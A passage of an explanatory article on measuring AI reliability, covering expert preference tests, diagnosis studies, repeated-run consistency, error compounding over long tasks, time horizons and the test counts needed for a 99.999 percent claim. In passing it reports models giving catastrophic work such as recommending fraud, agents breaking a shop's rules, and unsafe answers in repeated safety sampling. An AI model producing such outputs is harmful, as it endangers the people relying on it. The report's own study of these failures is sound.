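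An estimated effect of 219 billion standard deviations is easy to recognize as an error, but the programs also made a less obvious error in the ranges they gave for their estimates. A 95 percent range should contain the true value 95 times in 100. Most human entries fell short of that, and the model's eight better programs generally fell further short, even though their ranges were wider. This is a silent error because a range that misses too often looks like any other range, and it affected even the programs that gave good estimates.

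### Why winning half the comparisons is not a failure rate

Most professional work has no known right answer to check against. For such work, OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test in which experts say which of two pieces of work they prefer. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with 14 years of experience on average based the tasks on their own work. A task takes a professional about seven hours and might call for a slide deck, a spreadsheet or an engineering design.

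For a subset of 220 tasks, experts in the same occupation compared model and human work without being told which was which, taking more than an hour over each comparison. Every model attempted each task three times, and three experts marked each attempt. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6 percent of its work rated as good as or better than the professional's. Perrett and colleagues cite 74.9 percent for the later GPT-5.2. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as leading in professional work, but a top ranking doesn't show how often a model fails.

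A model that wins about 50 percent of its comparisons with a professional could be making serious mistakes on 0.01 percent of tasks or on half of them. If both make a serious mistake only once in 10,000 tasks, and experts choose between their work based on layout, each will win about half the time. The result will be about the same if both make a serious mistake on every second task.

A preference test can at best limit the difference between the model's failure rate, *m*, and the professional's, *h*. This difference, *m* − *h*, equals the share of tasks on which only the model fails minus the share on which only the professional fails. If experts always prefer sound work to failed work, the model loses every comparison in which it alone fails, so *m* − *h* cannot exceed the share of comparisons it loses. Under that assumption, GPT-5.2's failure rate is at most 25 percentage points above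 the professional's. The professional's own failure rate remains unknown, and experts do not always choose so reliably. On GDPval, two experts agreed 71 percent of the time.

GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. More than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares until instructions to check the layout removed them. Those instructions, along with other changes, raised its win rate by five percentage points. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate how serious the model's losses were. About 3 percent of the ratings were "catastrophic", for work that was harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. About 26 percent were "bad", meaning unfit for use. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human version, and in 23 percent of cases the new expert thought the model's work was better.

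These are percentages of losses, not of all tasks. GPT-5 won 39 percent of its comparisons and so lost at most 61 percent. Losses rated catastrophic therefore made up at most about 2 percent of all its work (0.61 × 0.03), and losses rated unfit for use at most about 18 percent. The true shares of catastrophic and unusable work could be higher, because nobody rated the wins for severity, and an expert can prefer a well-presented report that contains a dangerous mistake. Nobody rated the professionals' work for severity either, so the 2 percent can't be compared with a human rate.

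The test also favours models because each task comes with full instructions and there is no client to question. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 percent of their length in an earlier version of the test, leaving out details such as where to find a figure, GPT-5 did worse. The models' work was also not fully anonymous, since Grok sometimes mentioned its own name and OpenAI's models often used dashes.

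The model's speed advantage also depends on whether review and rework are counted. GPT-5 finished a task in about 4.5 minutes, 90 times faster than a professional, who needed 404 minutes on average. But somebody then has to review the work, which takes 109 minutes, and redo it if it is not good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues use the share of comparisons that the model did not win, 61 percent, as the chance of redoing it. The expected time is then 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times faster than the professional. This calculation overstates the need for rework, because much of the losing work was usable. It also favors the model by assuming that the reviewer catches every serious mistake, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

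### Diagnosis, with and without doctors in the test

Two studies of medical diagnosis reach almost opposite conclusions, partly because only one of them includes doctors. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 published teaching cases. They revealed each case in steps, from the first symptoms to the treatment, and at each step asked questions with several correct options.

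The models scored between 81 and 90 percent overall. Rao and colleagues also calculated a stricter failure rate, which counts an answer as wrong unless it includes every correct option and no incorrect one. By that measure, the models did worst at differential diagnosis (listing the conditions that might explain the symptoms), where failure rates often exceeded 80 percent. The hospital group's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, makes the stronger claim that all the models failed more than 80 percent of the time.

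An all-or-nothing rule can turn fairly good answers into a high failure rate. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each of them correctly 85 percent of the time, independently. It will get all ten right only 20 percent of the time (0.85¹⁰), and so fail 80 percent of the time. The strict measure makes sense if one omission could kill a patient, but it also counts a harmless extra suggestion as a complete failure. Rao and colleagues switched off web search and the optional reasoning settings, so their results are a baseline, not the best the models could do. A good doctor might also fail often under this rule, but they did not test clinicians and say that their study cannot answer questions about human performance.

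*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's 2024 model o1 with two experienced physicians on 79 real cases from a Boston emergency department. The model and the physicians each listed likely diagnoses at three stages, and two other physicians marked the lists without knowing who had written them. The percentages below are the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

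| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment on arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Examination by an emergency physician | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model's lead over the better physician was largest when the patient arrived, when the least information was available. Rao and colleagues found models weakest at a similar stage. Both findings can be true, because doctors also do badly then. An answer key is enough to measure how often a model fails, but judging whether replacing a doctor would help requires the doctor's score too. A model can be "superhuman", the word used in Brodeur and colleagues' title, and still miss the diagnosis in one case out of three.

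The margins are also small. On arrival, o1 got 52 cases right and the better physician got 43. On admission, the difference was three cases. If the lists are treated as separate samples, the nine-case gap could easily be chance, though the 14-case gap with the other physician probably is not. According to epocrates, a medical information service, the version published in *Science* in April 2026 covers 76 cases and gives similar figures for arrival, 67.1 percent for the model and 50.0 to 55.3 percent for the physicians.

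Brodeur and colleagues tested whether their two markers could tell the model's lists from the physicians'. Both usually said they couldn't. One said so 83.5 percent of the time and identified the source correctly in 14.8 percent of cases. If both percentages refer to all the lists, he guessed on 16.5 percent and was right about nine times in ten. The other marker guessed about as often but was usually wrong. The marking was therefore mostly blind, though perhaps not entirely for the first marker.

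*Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* reports that models matched or beat a mid-career physician on a prenatal diagnosis examination. On questions based on patient cases, however, even the best model trailed the chief physician by up to 25 percentage points. A hospital that compared the model only with the mid-career physician would get a much more favorable result, as Microsoft did when it used ordinary commercial transcribers for comparison. Results from two physicians are also weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

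### How many tasks a comparison needs

All these tests are too small to compare reliable workers. If a professional fails on 0.5 percent of tasks and a model on 1 percent, we would expect about one human failure and two model failures on GDPval's 220 tasks. Having three experts mark three attempts at each task makes the results for those tasks steadier, but it doesn't increase the number of tasks.

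Statisticians choose the size of such a test by setting two risks. A 5 percent significance level means that if the two failure rates are really equal, the test will report a difference only 5 percent of the time. A power of 80 percent means that if the rates really are 1 and 0.5 percent, the test will detect the difference 80 percent of the time. For failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of tasks each side must do is approximately

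*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two chosen risks. With *p*₁ = 0.01 and *p*₂ = 0.005, the bracket is 0.0149 and the squared difference is 0.000025, which gives about 4,700 tasks for each side. On average, the model would then fail about 47 tasks and the professional 23 or 24.

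GDPval's averages give a rough estimate of what this comparison would cost. A task takes a professional 404 minutes and costs $361 at median wages, so 4,700 tasks would take about 31,600 hours, or 16 people working for a year, and cost $1.7 million. Running the model would cost about $3,600 at GPT-5's prices. Experts would also have to mark both sets of work. At 109 minutes and $86 for each of 9,400 pieces, marking would add about 17,000 hours and $800,000, even if one expert per piece is enough. The total is around $2.5 million, and probably more, because experienced professionals earn more than the median.

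Each further nine multiplies the number of tasks by ten. The table gives the cost of the professional's side alone.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Tasks for each side | Professional's time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 2,900 hours | $160,000 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 | 31,600 hours | $1.7 million |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 | 316,000 hours | $17 million |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 4.7 million | 31.6 million hours | $1.7 billion |

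Giving the model and the professional the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed, because tasks on which both succeed or both fail don't show which is better. If their failures are independent, the comparison still needs about 4,700 tasks. If the professional fails only on tasks that the model also fails, their results differ on just 0.5 percent of tasks, and about 1,600 tasks are enough. Real work probably falls in between. Stolcke and Droppo found that speakers who were hard for the machine to transcribe tended to be hard for people too, with correlations of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome.

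A comparison takes much less time when the tasks are short. If a prescription query takes a pharmacist five minutes, she can answer 4,700 of them in about 390 hours, or ten working weeks. The chain could therefore feasibly test whether its assistant fails twice as often as she does, when failure rates are around one query in 100. To tell one failure in 100,000 from one in 200,000, each side would have to answer 4.7 million queries, which is almost 13 years' worth at 1,000 a day.

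## Consistency across repeated runs and long tasks

Testing an assistant once on each prescription query shows how often it is right, but not whether it would answer the same query correctly if asked again. To find that out, testers run every task several times and report one of two numbers. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^*k* (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* succeed. Both are averages over the tasks in the test, and both equal the ordinary success rate when *k* is 1.

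Assistants A and B, from the earlier example, are both 90 percent accurate, but A always fails on the same one of its ten queries, while B fails at random. Over eight runs, A answers the other nine queries correctly every time. If B's failures are independent and equally likely on every query, it has about a 43 percent chance of answering any given query correctly all eight times.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
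|---|---|---|
| Success rate on one run | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight runs (pass@8) | 90% | 99.999999% |
| Eight successes in eight runs (pass^8) | 90% | 43% |

B's chance of succeeding at least once in eight runs is 1 − 0.1⁸, and its chance of succeeding in all eight is 0.9⁸. A's figures don't change with repetition, because it gets the same queries right and the same one wrong every time.

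Pass@*k* is a sensible measure when something can pick out the successful run, as automatic tests do for a computer program. A patient gets one answer and has no such test, so B's pass@*k* score of eight nines doesn't help her. If eight patients ask about the same pair of drugs, pass^8 is closer to what the pharmacy chain needs, because it measures the chance that all eight get the right answer.

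*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* tries at the same task. An agent is a system in which a language model takes actions through other software as well as writing text. The agents in the test handled requests to a shop or an airline from a customer played by another model. A run succeeded if the database ended up in the one correct state and the agent had told the customer everything she needed to know. GPT-4o, among the best models in 2024, succeeded on about 61 percent of the 115 shop tasks in a single try, but its pass^8 was only about 25 percent.

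GPT-4o's pass^8 would have stayed at 61 percent if it had always failed the same 39 percent of tasks, like Assistant A, and fallen to 2 percent (0.61⁸) if it had had a 61 percent chance of passing every task, like Assistant B. The real figure lies in between, so the model must have handled some tasks fairly dependably and others erratically. Some of the variation came from the simulated customer, who worded the request differently each time. The marking was also lenient in one respect, since an agent could pass even if it broke the shop's rules by returning goods without asking the customer to confirm.

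To estimate pass^*k*, testers run a task *n* times, count the *c* successes, and calculate what share of all possible groups of *k* runs contains only successes:

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), averaged over the tasks

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. If four of five runs succeed, there are ten ways to choose three runs, and four of them contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.4. Cubing the success rate of 0.8 would give 0.51, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average. The formula needs at least *k* runs of each task, so ten runs can't show whether a query would be answered correctly 1,000 times in a row.

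*SEATauBench* (2026), a version of this kind of test for Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the ordinary success rate to separate consistency from ability. Assistant A scores 1 on this ratio and B scores 0.81. The separation is incomplete because, for an agent like B with the same success rate *p* on every task, the ratio is *p*², which rises as the agent gets better.

### Twelve measures of 15 models

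Rabanser and colleagues measure, among other things, whether repeated runs agree. The latest version of their study covers 15 models released over 24 months, up to Claude Opus 4.7. They test agents on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 of the original 50 that contained errors. They also use GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Each agent did every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

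The twelve metrics fall into four dimensions. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The scores in the table come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page of the project's public dashboard.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of a task all succeed or all fail | 0.795 |
| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action | 0.857 |
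| | Action order | Whether they use them in the same order | 0.754 |
| | Resources | How steady the cost and time are | 0.811 |
| Robustness | Faults | Share of accuracy kept when tools break down | 1.000 |
| | Environment | Share kept when data formats or tools change | 0.894 |
| | Wording | Share kept when someone rephrases the request | 0.872 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.728 |
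| | Discrimination | How often a success gets higher confidence than a failure | 0.567 |
| | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and result | 0.695 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule | 0.949 |
| | Harm | One minus the average severity when it does break one | 0.375 |

With five runs per task, an outcome score of 0.795 means that two runs of the same task ended differently about 13 percent of the time. The discrimination score is more worrying for anyone who hopes to check only the cases where a model is unsure. Given a random success and a random failure, GPT-5.2 was more confident about the success 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. For most of the models on τ-bench, confidence carried no information about which results were right.

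The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. GPT-5.2 scored 0.81, but its accuracy on the same tasks was 60.3 percent. Reading 0.81 as a success rate would understate its failure rate by about half. No value of this score corresponds to 99.999 percent accuracy, since an agent can fail consistently and report low confidence when it does.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but the overall reliability score rose slowly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a blog post by the software company causaLens, reports that in an earlier version of the study, with 14 models, accuracy on GAIA rose by 0.21 a year and reliability by 0.03. Recent models give more accurate confidence estimates and break fewer rules, but their outcome consistency has improved little, and smaller models are often at least as consistent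 as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can do a task in more ways.

Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from how the scores work. Most models already score near the maximum when tools break down or formats change, so those metrics have little room to rise. Even perfect robustness would add less than 0.03 to GPT-5.2's overall score. The outcome metric, (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on a task, can also fall while an agent improves. An agent that succeeds 10 percent of the time on every task scores 0.64. At 50 percent it scores 0, and it has to reach 90 percent to score 0.64 again. On a hard test, several years of real progress could therefore produce no gain in measured consistency. Users still get erratic results, but a sevenfold difference in slopes doesn't measure how far reliability has fallen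 behind.

A review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, strongly recommended the 14-model version but raised other objections. Equal weights make little sense across different uses, because a bank cares far more about a wrong payment than about an unpredictable computing bill. GAIA and τ-bench are both general tests, so they provide little evidence about medicine or law. The confidence figures come from asking the model how sure it is, and its answer can depend on how the question is asked. The metrics may also overlap, in which case the average counts one strength twice. The review also objected to using a language model to judge how harmful each breach is, though this affects only the safety score, which the overall average leaves out. Rabanser and colleagues add that running the agents at temperature zero removes one source of variation, so agents in ordinary use may be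 less consistent than those tested.

In *New Paper*, a summary of their own work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also estimate how accurate an agent would have to be before its consistency stopped mattering. For unsupervised high-stakes work, they put the threshold at three to five nines (99.9 to 99.999 percent), and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. This is a judgement and does not follow from their measurements. They expect each further nine to be as hard to gain as the one before, so they reject a straight-line projection of their reliability scores, which they say would reach 100 percent in about three years.

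### What one to three samples miss

Safety tests often send each prompt to a model only once. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sent each prompt 100 times at each temperature setting. The prompts concerned safety and security risks, and failures included harmful answers and answers to requests that the model should have refused. The model failed in about 5.5 percent of runs at temperature zero, 6.8 percent at 0.7 and 7.6 percent at 1.0, so the failure rate at zero was only about a quarter lower than at 1.0. These are rates of unsafe behaviour and can't be used as rates of wrong answers.

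If a prompt fails in 5.5 percent of runs, a single run will look fine 94.5 percent of the time, and three runs will all look fine 84 percent of the time (0.945³). With a hundred runs, all hundred will look fine less than half a percent of the time. Broadwater then compared four models, including GPT-4o, on about 225 prompts. The models looked similar with three or fewer samples per prompt, but larger samples showed substantial differences in how often they failed.

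Broadwater concludes that shallow testing underestimates the risk, which is true of any one prompt but not of the average. At an average failure rate of 5.5 percent, running each of 225 prompts once would produce about 12 failures, and the average over many such tests would be correct. The tester would not know whether those 12 prompts always fail or happened to fail that time. A hundred repeats can also add less information than expected, because at temperature zero a model often gives nearly the same answer each time. The 5.5 percent average could therefore come largely from a few prompts that fail almost always, and failures do tend to concentrate on certain inputs.

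The pharmacy chain can therefore estimate the overall failure rate better by testing 1,000 different queries than by asking ten queries 100 times each. But to find out which queries need a pharmacist, it has to ask each one repeatedly.

### How errors add up over steps

Many agent tasks have far more steps than the twenty in the prescription example. An agent that gets each step right with probability *p* gets two steps right with probability *p* × *p*, and *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*.

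| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each additional nine in an agent's per-step accuracy, such as going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, lets it do ten times as many steps at the same overall success rate. At 99.9 percent per step, it finishes a 1,000-step task 37 percent of the time, and at 99.999 percent, it finishes 99 percent of the time. To finish that task 99.999 percent of the time, it could fail on only one step in 100 million.

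One can also ask how long a task an agent can do at a given success rate *s*. Solving *pᴴ* = *s* for the number of steps *H* gives

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

An agent that is 99 percent accurate per step has about a 50 percent chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.5 percent, it has the same chance of completing 138. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. The half-point gain looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it doubles the number of steps the agent can complete at the same success rate.

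The formula assumes that every step has the same error rate, that errors are independent, and that the agent never recovers from one. Errors that come in clusters do less damage to long tasks than the formula predicts. Suppose an agent gets 99 percent of steps right in one session out of ten and every step right in the other nine, for an average of 99.9 percent. It will finish about 90 percent of its 1,000-step tasks, compared with 37 percent if its errors were independent. But when two people check the same work, dependence between their errors lets more mistakes through than independence would predict.

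Recovery can matter even more. If the agent repairs nine out of ten of its errors before they do harm, its effective error rate per step falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and its success rate over 1,000 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. To reach 99.999 percent for the whole task, it would have to repair all but one in 100,000 of its errors. That is hard for an agent that checks its own work. If it misread a patient's weight, it will probably approve the dose it calculated from that weight. Repairs can also go wrong, as they did in the Bell System's telephone switches. Some actions, such as sending a prescription to the wrong patient, can't be undone even if the agent notices the mistake.

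### Adding up numbers for a very long time

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one or more words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so a failure can only come from carrying out the steps.

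Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models in this part of the study, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its attempts. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be about 4.5 percent per turn, which is hard to reconcile with near-perfect accuracy on the first step. When measured directly, accuracy fell from turn to turn.

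One possible cause was the length of the conversation. Another was that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect when the history contained no errors, but they did worse as the share of errors rose. Telling models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem, but deleting the earlier turns reduced it.

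Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Such models also completed far more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number of additions each model could do in one turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 did 432, Grok 4 did 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,750 steps, or about 99.99 percent accuracy per step. On this very simple task, then, a 2025 model's error rate per step was about ten times what 99.999 percent accuracy allows, and it still got up to one in five whole tasks wrong.

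An ordinary program would do these additions without errors, and Sinha and colleagues accept that success here is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. In real work there are many possible actions, some steps are much harder than others, and several plans may be correct. Their scoring also gave no credit for mistakes that a model later corrected. The models are a year old, and systems that check every small step can go much further, as one did in a million-step experiment (see the section on ways to lower the error rate).

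A newer experiment, *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), varied the number of instructions a model had to apply at once. GPT-4o mini was given meaningless texts and a list of rules, each replacing one word with another. Each word to be replaced counted as one trial, and there were 642,430 trials. The model could apply 37 or 38 rules while getting 95 percent of replacements right, but only 18 or 19 when the texts contained the highest density of words to replace. Accuracy per step therefore depended on how much else the model had to do. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and the task differs from the running totals. However, Kutomanov also describes SEQUOR, a 2026 test that uses constraints from real conversations, in which models' compliance with even a single constraint fell by more than 11 percent over 50 turns. An error rate measured on the first few steps of a job is therefore likely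 to be too low for the rest of it.

### Time horizons

Steps are hard to count in real work because people divide the same task differently. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They gave agents tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, and fitted a curve showing how the success rate falls as the human time rises. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts 50 percent success. The 80 percent horizon is shorter because the agent has to succeed more often. Neither horizon measures how long the agent itself works.

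METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated the time horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes, and found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The highest estimate so far is at least 16 hours, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR added this estimate to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, and warns there that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the true value could be considerably higher.

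Toby Ord, a philosopher, proposed a simple explanation for such curves in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In his constant-hazard model, an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of human working time, whatever it has done before. This is the rule for independent steps again, with minutes in place of steps. Success falls by half over each further stretch of the same length, like the radioactivity of a decaying substance. If *T*₅₀ is the 50 percent horizon, the horizon at success rate *s* is

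*Tₛ* = *T*₅₀ × ln(*s*) / ln(0.5)

A 50 percent horizon of 16 hours then gives the following.

| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds |
| 99.99% | 8 seconds |
| 99.999% | 0.8 seconds |

METR also reports 80 percent horizons, which can be used to check the first step of this extrapolation. Under the model, they should be 32 percent as long as the 50 percent horizons. The figures below are those METR first published for three language models in 2025.

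| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 52 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

The predicted 80 percent horizon is close for the oldest of the three models but more than three times too long for Claude Opus 4.5. Real tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and an agent that fails some short tasks every time will have a low 80 percent horizon even if it does well on long ones. If the ratio between the two horizons were the same as for Opus 4.5, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of about an hour and a half, instead of the predicted five hours.

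The figure of 0.8 seconds is only an illustration. METR has no tasks that take a person less than a second, and with a few hundred tasks it could not detect a failure rate of one in 100,000 at any task length. The figure also depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. METR fits a logistic curve, in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles. If such a curve has the same slope as Opus 4.5's and passes through 50 percent success at 16 hours, it reaches 99.999 percent at about 0.16 milliseconds, roughly 5,000 times shorter than under the constant-hazard model. Both curves fit the middle of the range tolerably, but no data support either one at 99.999 percent.

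The model is more useful for showing how much agents would have to improve to reach 99.999 percent accuracy. If a prescription query takes a pharmacist five minutes, an agent with a constant hazard and a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would get about one query in 280 wrong. To reach 99.999 percent, it would need a horizon of about 5,800 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. That is 8.5 doublings, which would take about two years if the horizon kept doubling every 89 days.

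This calculation makes 99.999 percent look much closer than the measurements justify. It applies a trend from software tasks to prescriptions, and it assumes that an agent that becomes able to complete longer tasks half the time also becomes more reliable on short ones. That did not always hold in METR's 2025 figures, where Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon nearly 80 percent longer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's but an 80 percent horizon five minutes shorter.

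## How many tests a 99.999 percent claim needs

To find out whether the pharmacy assistant gets fewer than one query in 100,000 wrong, the chain has to give it prescription queries and check the answers, because time horizons can't show this. The simplest plan is to require an unbroken run of correct answers long enough that a worse system would almost certainly have made at least one mistake.

If a system fails on a share *p* of queries, and its failures are independent, it will answer *n* queries without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At one failure in 100, it has a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 queries, so a clean run of 100 proves little. Its chance of getting through 299 is just under 5 percent. A tester who sees 299 correct answers and no failure can therefore claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below one in 100. That rate is the upper confidence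 bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to one minus the confidence and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − *p*)

The counts rise if the tester allows a failure or two.

| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Tests with no failure | Tests if one failure is allowed | Tests if two are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
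| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 474,000 | about 630,000 |

Before she starts, the tester has to decide how many failures to allow. If she plans for 300,000 answers with no failures but extends the test to 474,000 when she sees one, a system with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 has a 7.6 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent.

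Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, the formula simplifies to *n* = 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies use it when none of the *n* patients in their trials has had a particular side effect, taking 3/*n* as the upper limit of the risk. After 3,000 patients without liver damage, the limit is one in 1,000. A drug that never damages the liver would get the same limit, because the limit depends only on the size of the trial.

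The rule also applies to subgroups. If 5 percent of the pharmacy queries involve several interacting drugs, an error-free test of 300,000 queries contains about 15,000 of them, and the upper bound on the error rate for that group is only one in 5,000. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives an invented example. A detector on a driverless train is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in ten billion and two dark-skinned people in 100 million. With equal numbers of each, it just about meets the target on average while missing dark-skinned people at twice the permitted rate.

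All these counts assume that the test has the same mix of queries as real use. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, two testers run the same program on opposite mixes of cat and dog pictures and measure 94 and 86 percent accuracy. The program's accuracy on the actual mix of cats and dogs in Germany is 90.7 percent.

### Why a good system may not pass

A system that makes an average of one mistake per 100,000 queries is 99.999 percent accurate, but it will fail the 300,000-query test 95 percent of the time. The test allows no mistakes, and the system makes an average of three in that many queries. To have a good chance of passing, a system needs an error rate well below one in 100,000.

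| True failure rate | Times better than the target | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 2 | 22% |
| 1 in 430,000 | 4.3 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 74% |
| 1 in 1.34 million | 13.4 | 80% |
| 1 in 5.8 million | 58 | 95% |

A developer who wants an 80 percent chance of proving five nines this way therefore needs a system with slightly more than six.

Engineers call the chance of rejecting a good system the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated both for a test that runs until a set number of failures and accepts the system if reaching that number took long enough. They compared a good system with one that fails ten times as often. With the producer's risk at 5 percent,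 a test that ends at the first failure accepts the bad system more than half the time. If the test runs until the third failure, the consumer's risk falls to about 2 percent.

Allowing failures helps in the pharmacy's test too. With one allowed failure, a system needs to be 5.8 times better than the target to pass 80 percent of the time, and with two, 4.1 times. Wiesbrock gives a formula for a system whose true failure rate *p* is about half the target *p*₀:

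*n* = (*z*₁√[*p*(1 − *p*)] + *z*₂√[*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)])² / (*p* − *p*₀)²

*z*₁ is 0.84 for an 80 percent chance of passing, and *z*₂ is 1.645 for 95 percent confidence in the result. With a target of one failure in 100,000, *n* is about two million tests, in which the system may fail up to 12 times. The developer can therefore either build a system 13 times better than the claim or run a test nearly seven times longer.

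An easier way to pass is to repeat the test until one run has no errors. A system that is exactly 99.999 percent accurate has a 23 percent chance of passing at least one of five separate 300,000-query tests. An error-free run is therefore weak evidence unless the developer also reports the runs that had errors.

### Measuring the rate takes far more tests than bounding it

A run of 300,000 tests without a failure is compatible with a failure rate of one in 150,000 and with one in a billion. If the chain wants to know the actual rate, perhaps to compare two assistants, it has to keep testing until it has failures to count.

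The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimated rate and the true one, is √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]. For a true rate of one in 100,000 and a standard error of one in a million, *n* is 0.00001 / 0.000001², or ten million, the figure from Kim and colleagues quoted at the start. Ten million tests would produce about 100 failures, give or take ten. The relative error depends on the number of failures and is roughly one divided by its square root. In 300,000 tests, a tester would expect three failures, give or take 1.7, and could easily see one or five. A 95 percent range of plus or minus one in a million is stricter than a standard error of that size and takes about 38 million tests.

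These numbers are for ordinary random testing. Sampling aimed at likely failures can reduce them considerably.

### Repeats and near-copies

Suppose the chain has only 3,000 distinct queries and runs each one 100 times. Those 300,000 runs provide much less information than 300,000 independent tests would, because repeating a query adds less than testing a new one.

Survey statisticians use a correlation, ρ, to measure how alike runs of the same query are. It is 0 if two such runs are no more alike than runs of different queries, and 1 if they always end the same way. With *m* runs per query, the total number of runs divided by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, gives the equivalent number of independent tests. The last column applies the rule of three to that number.

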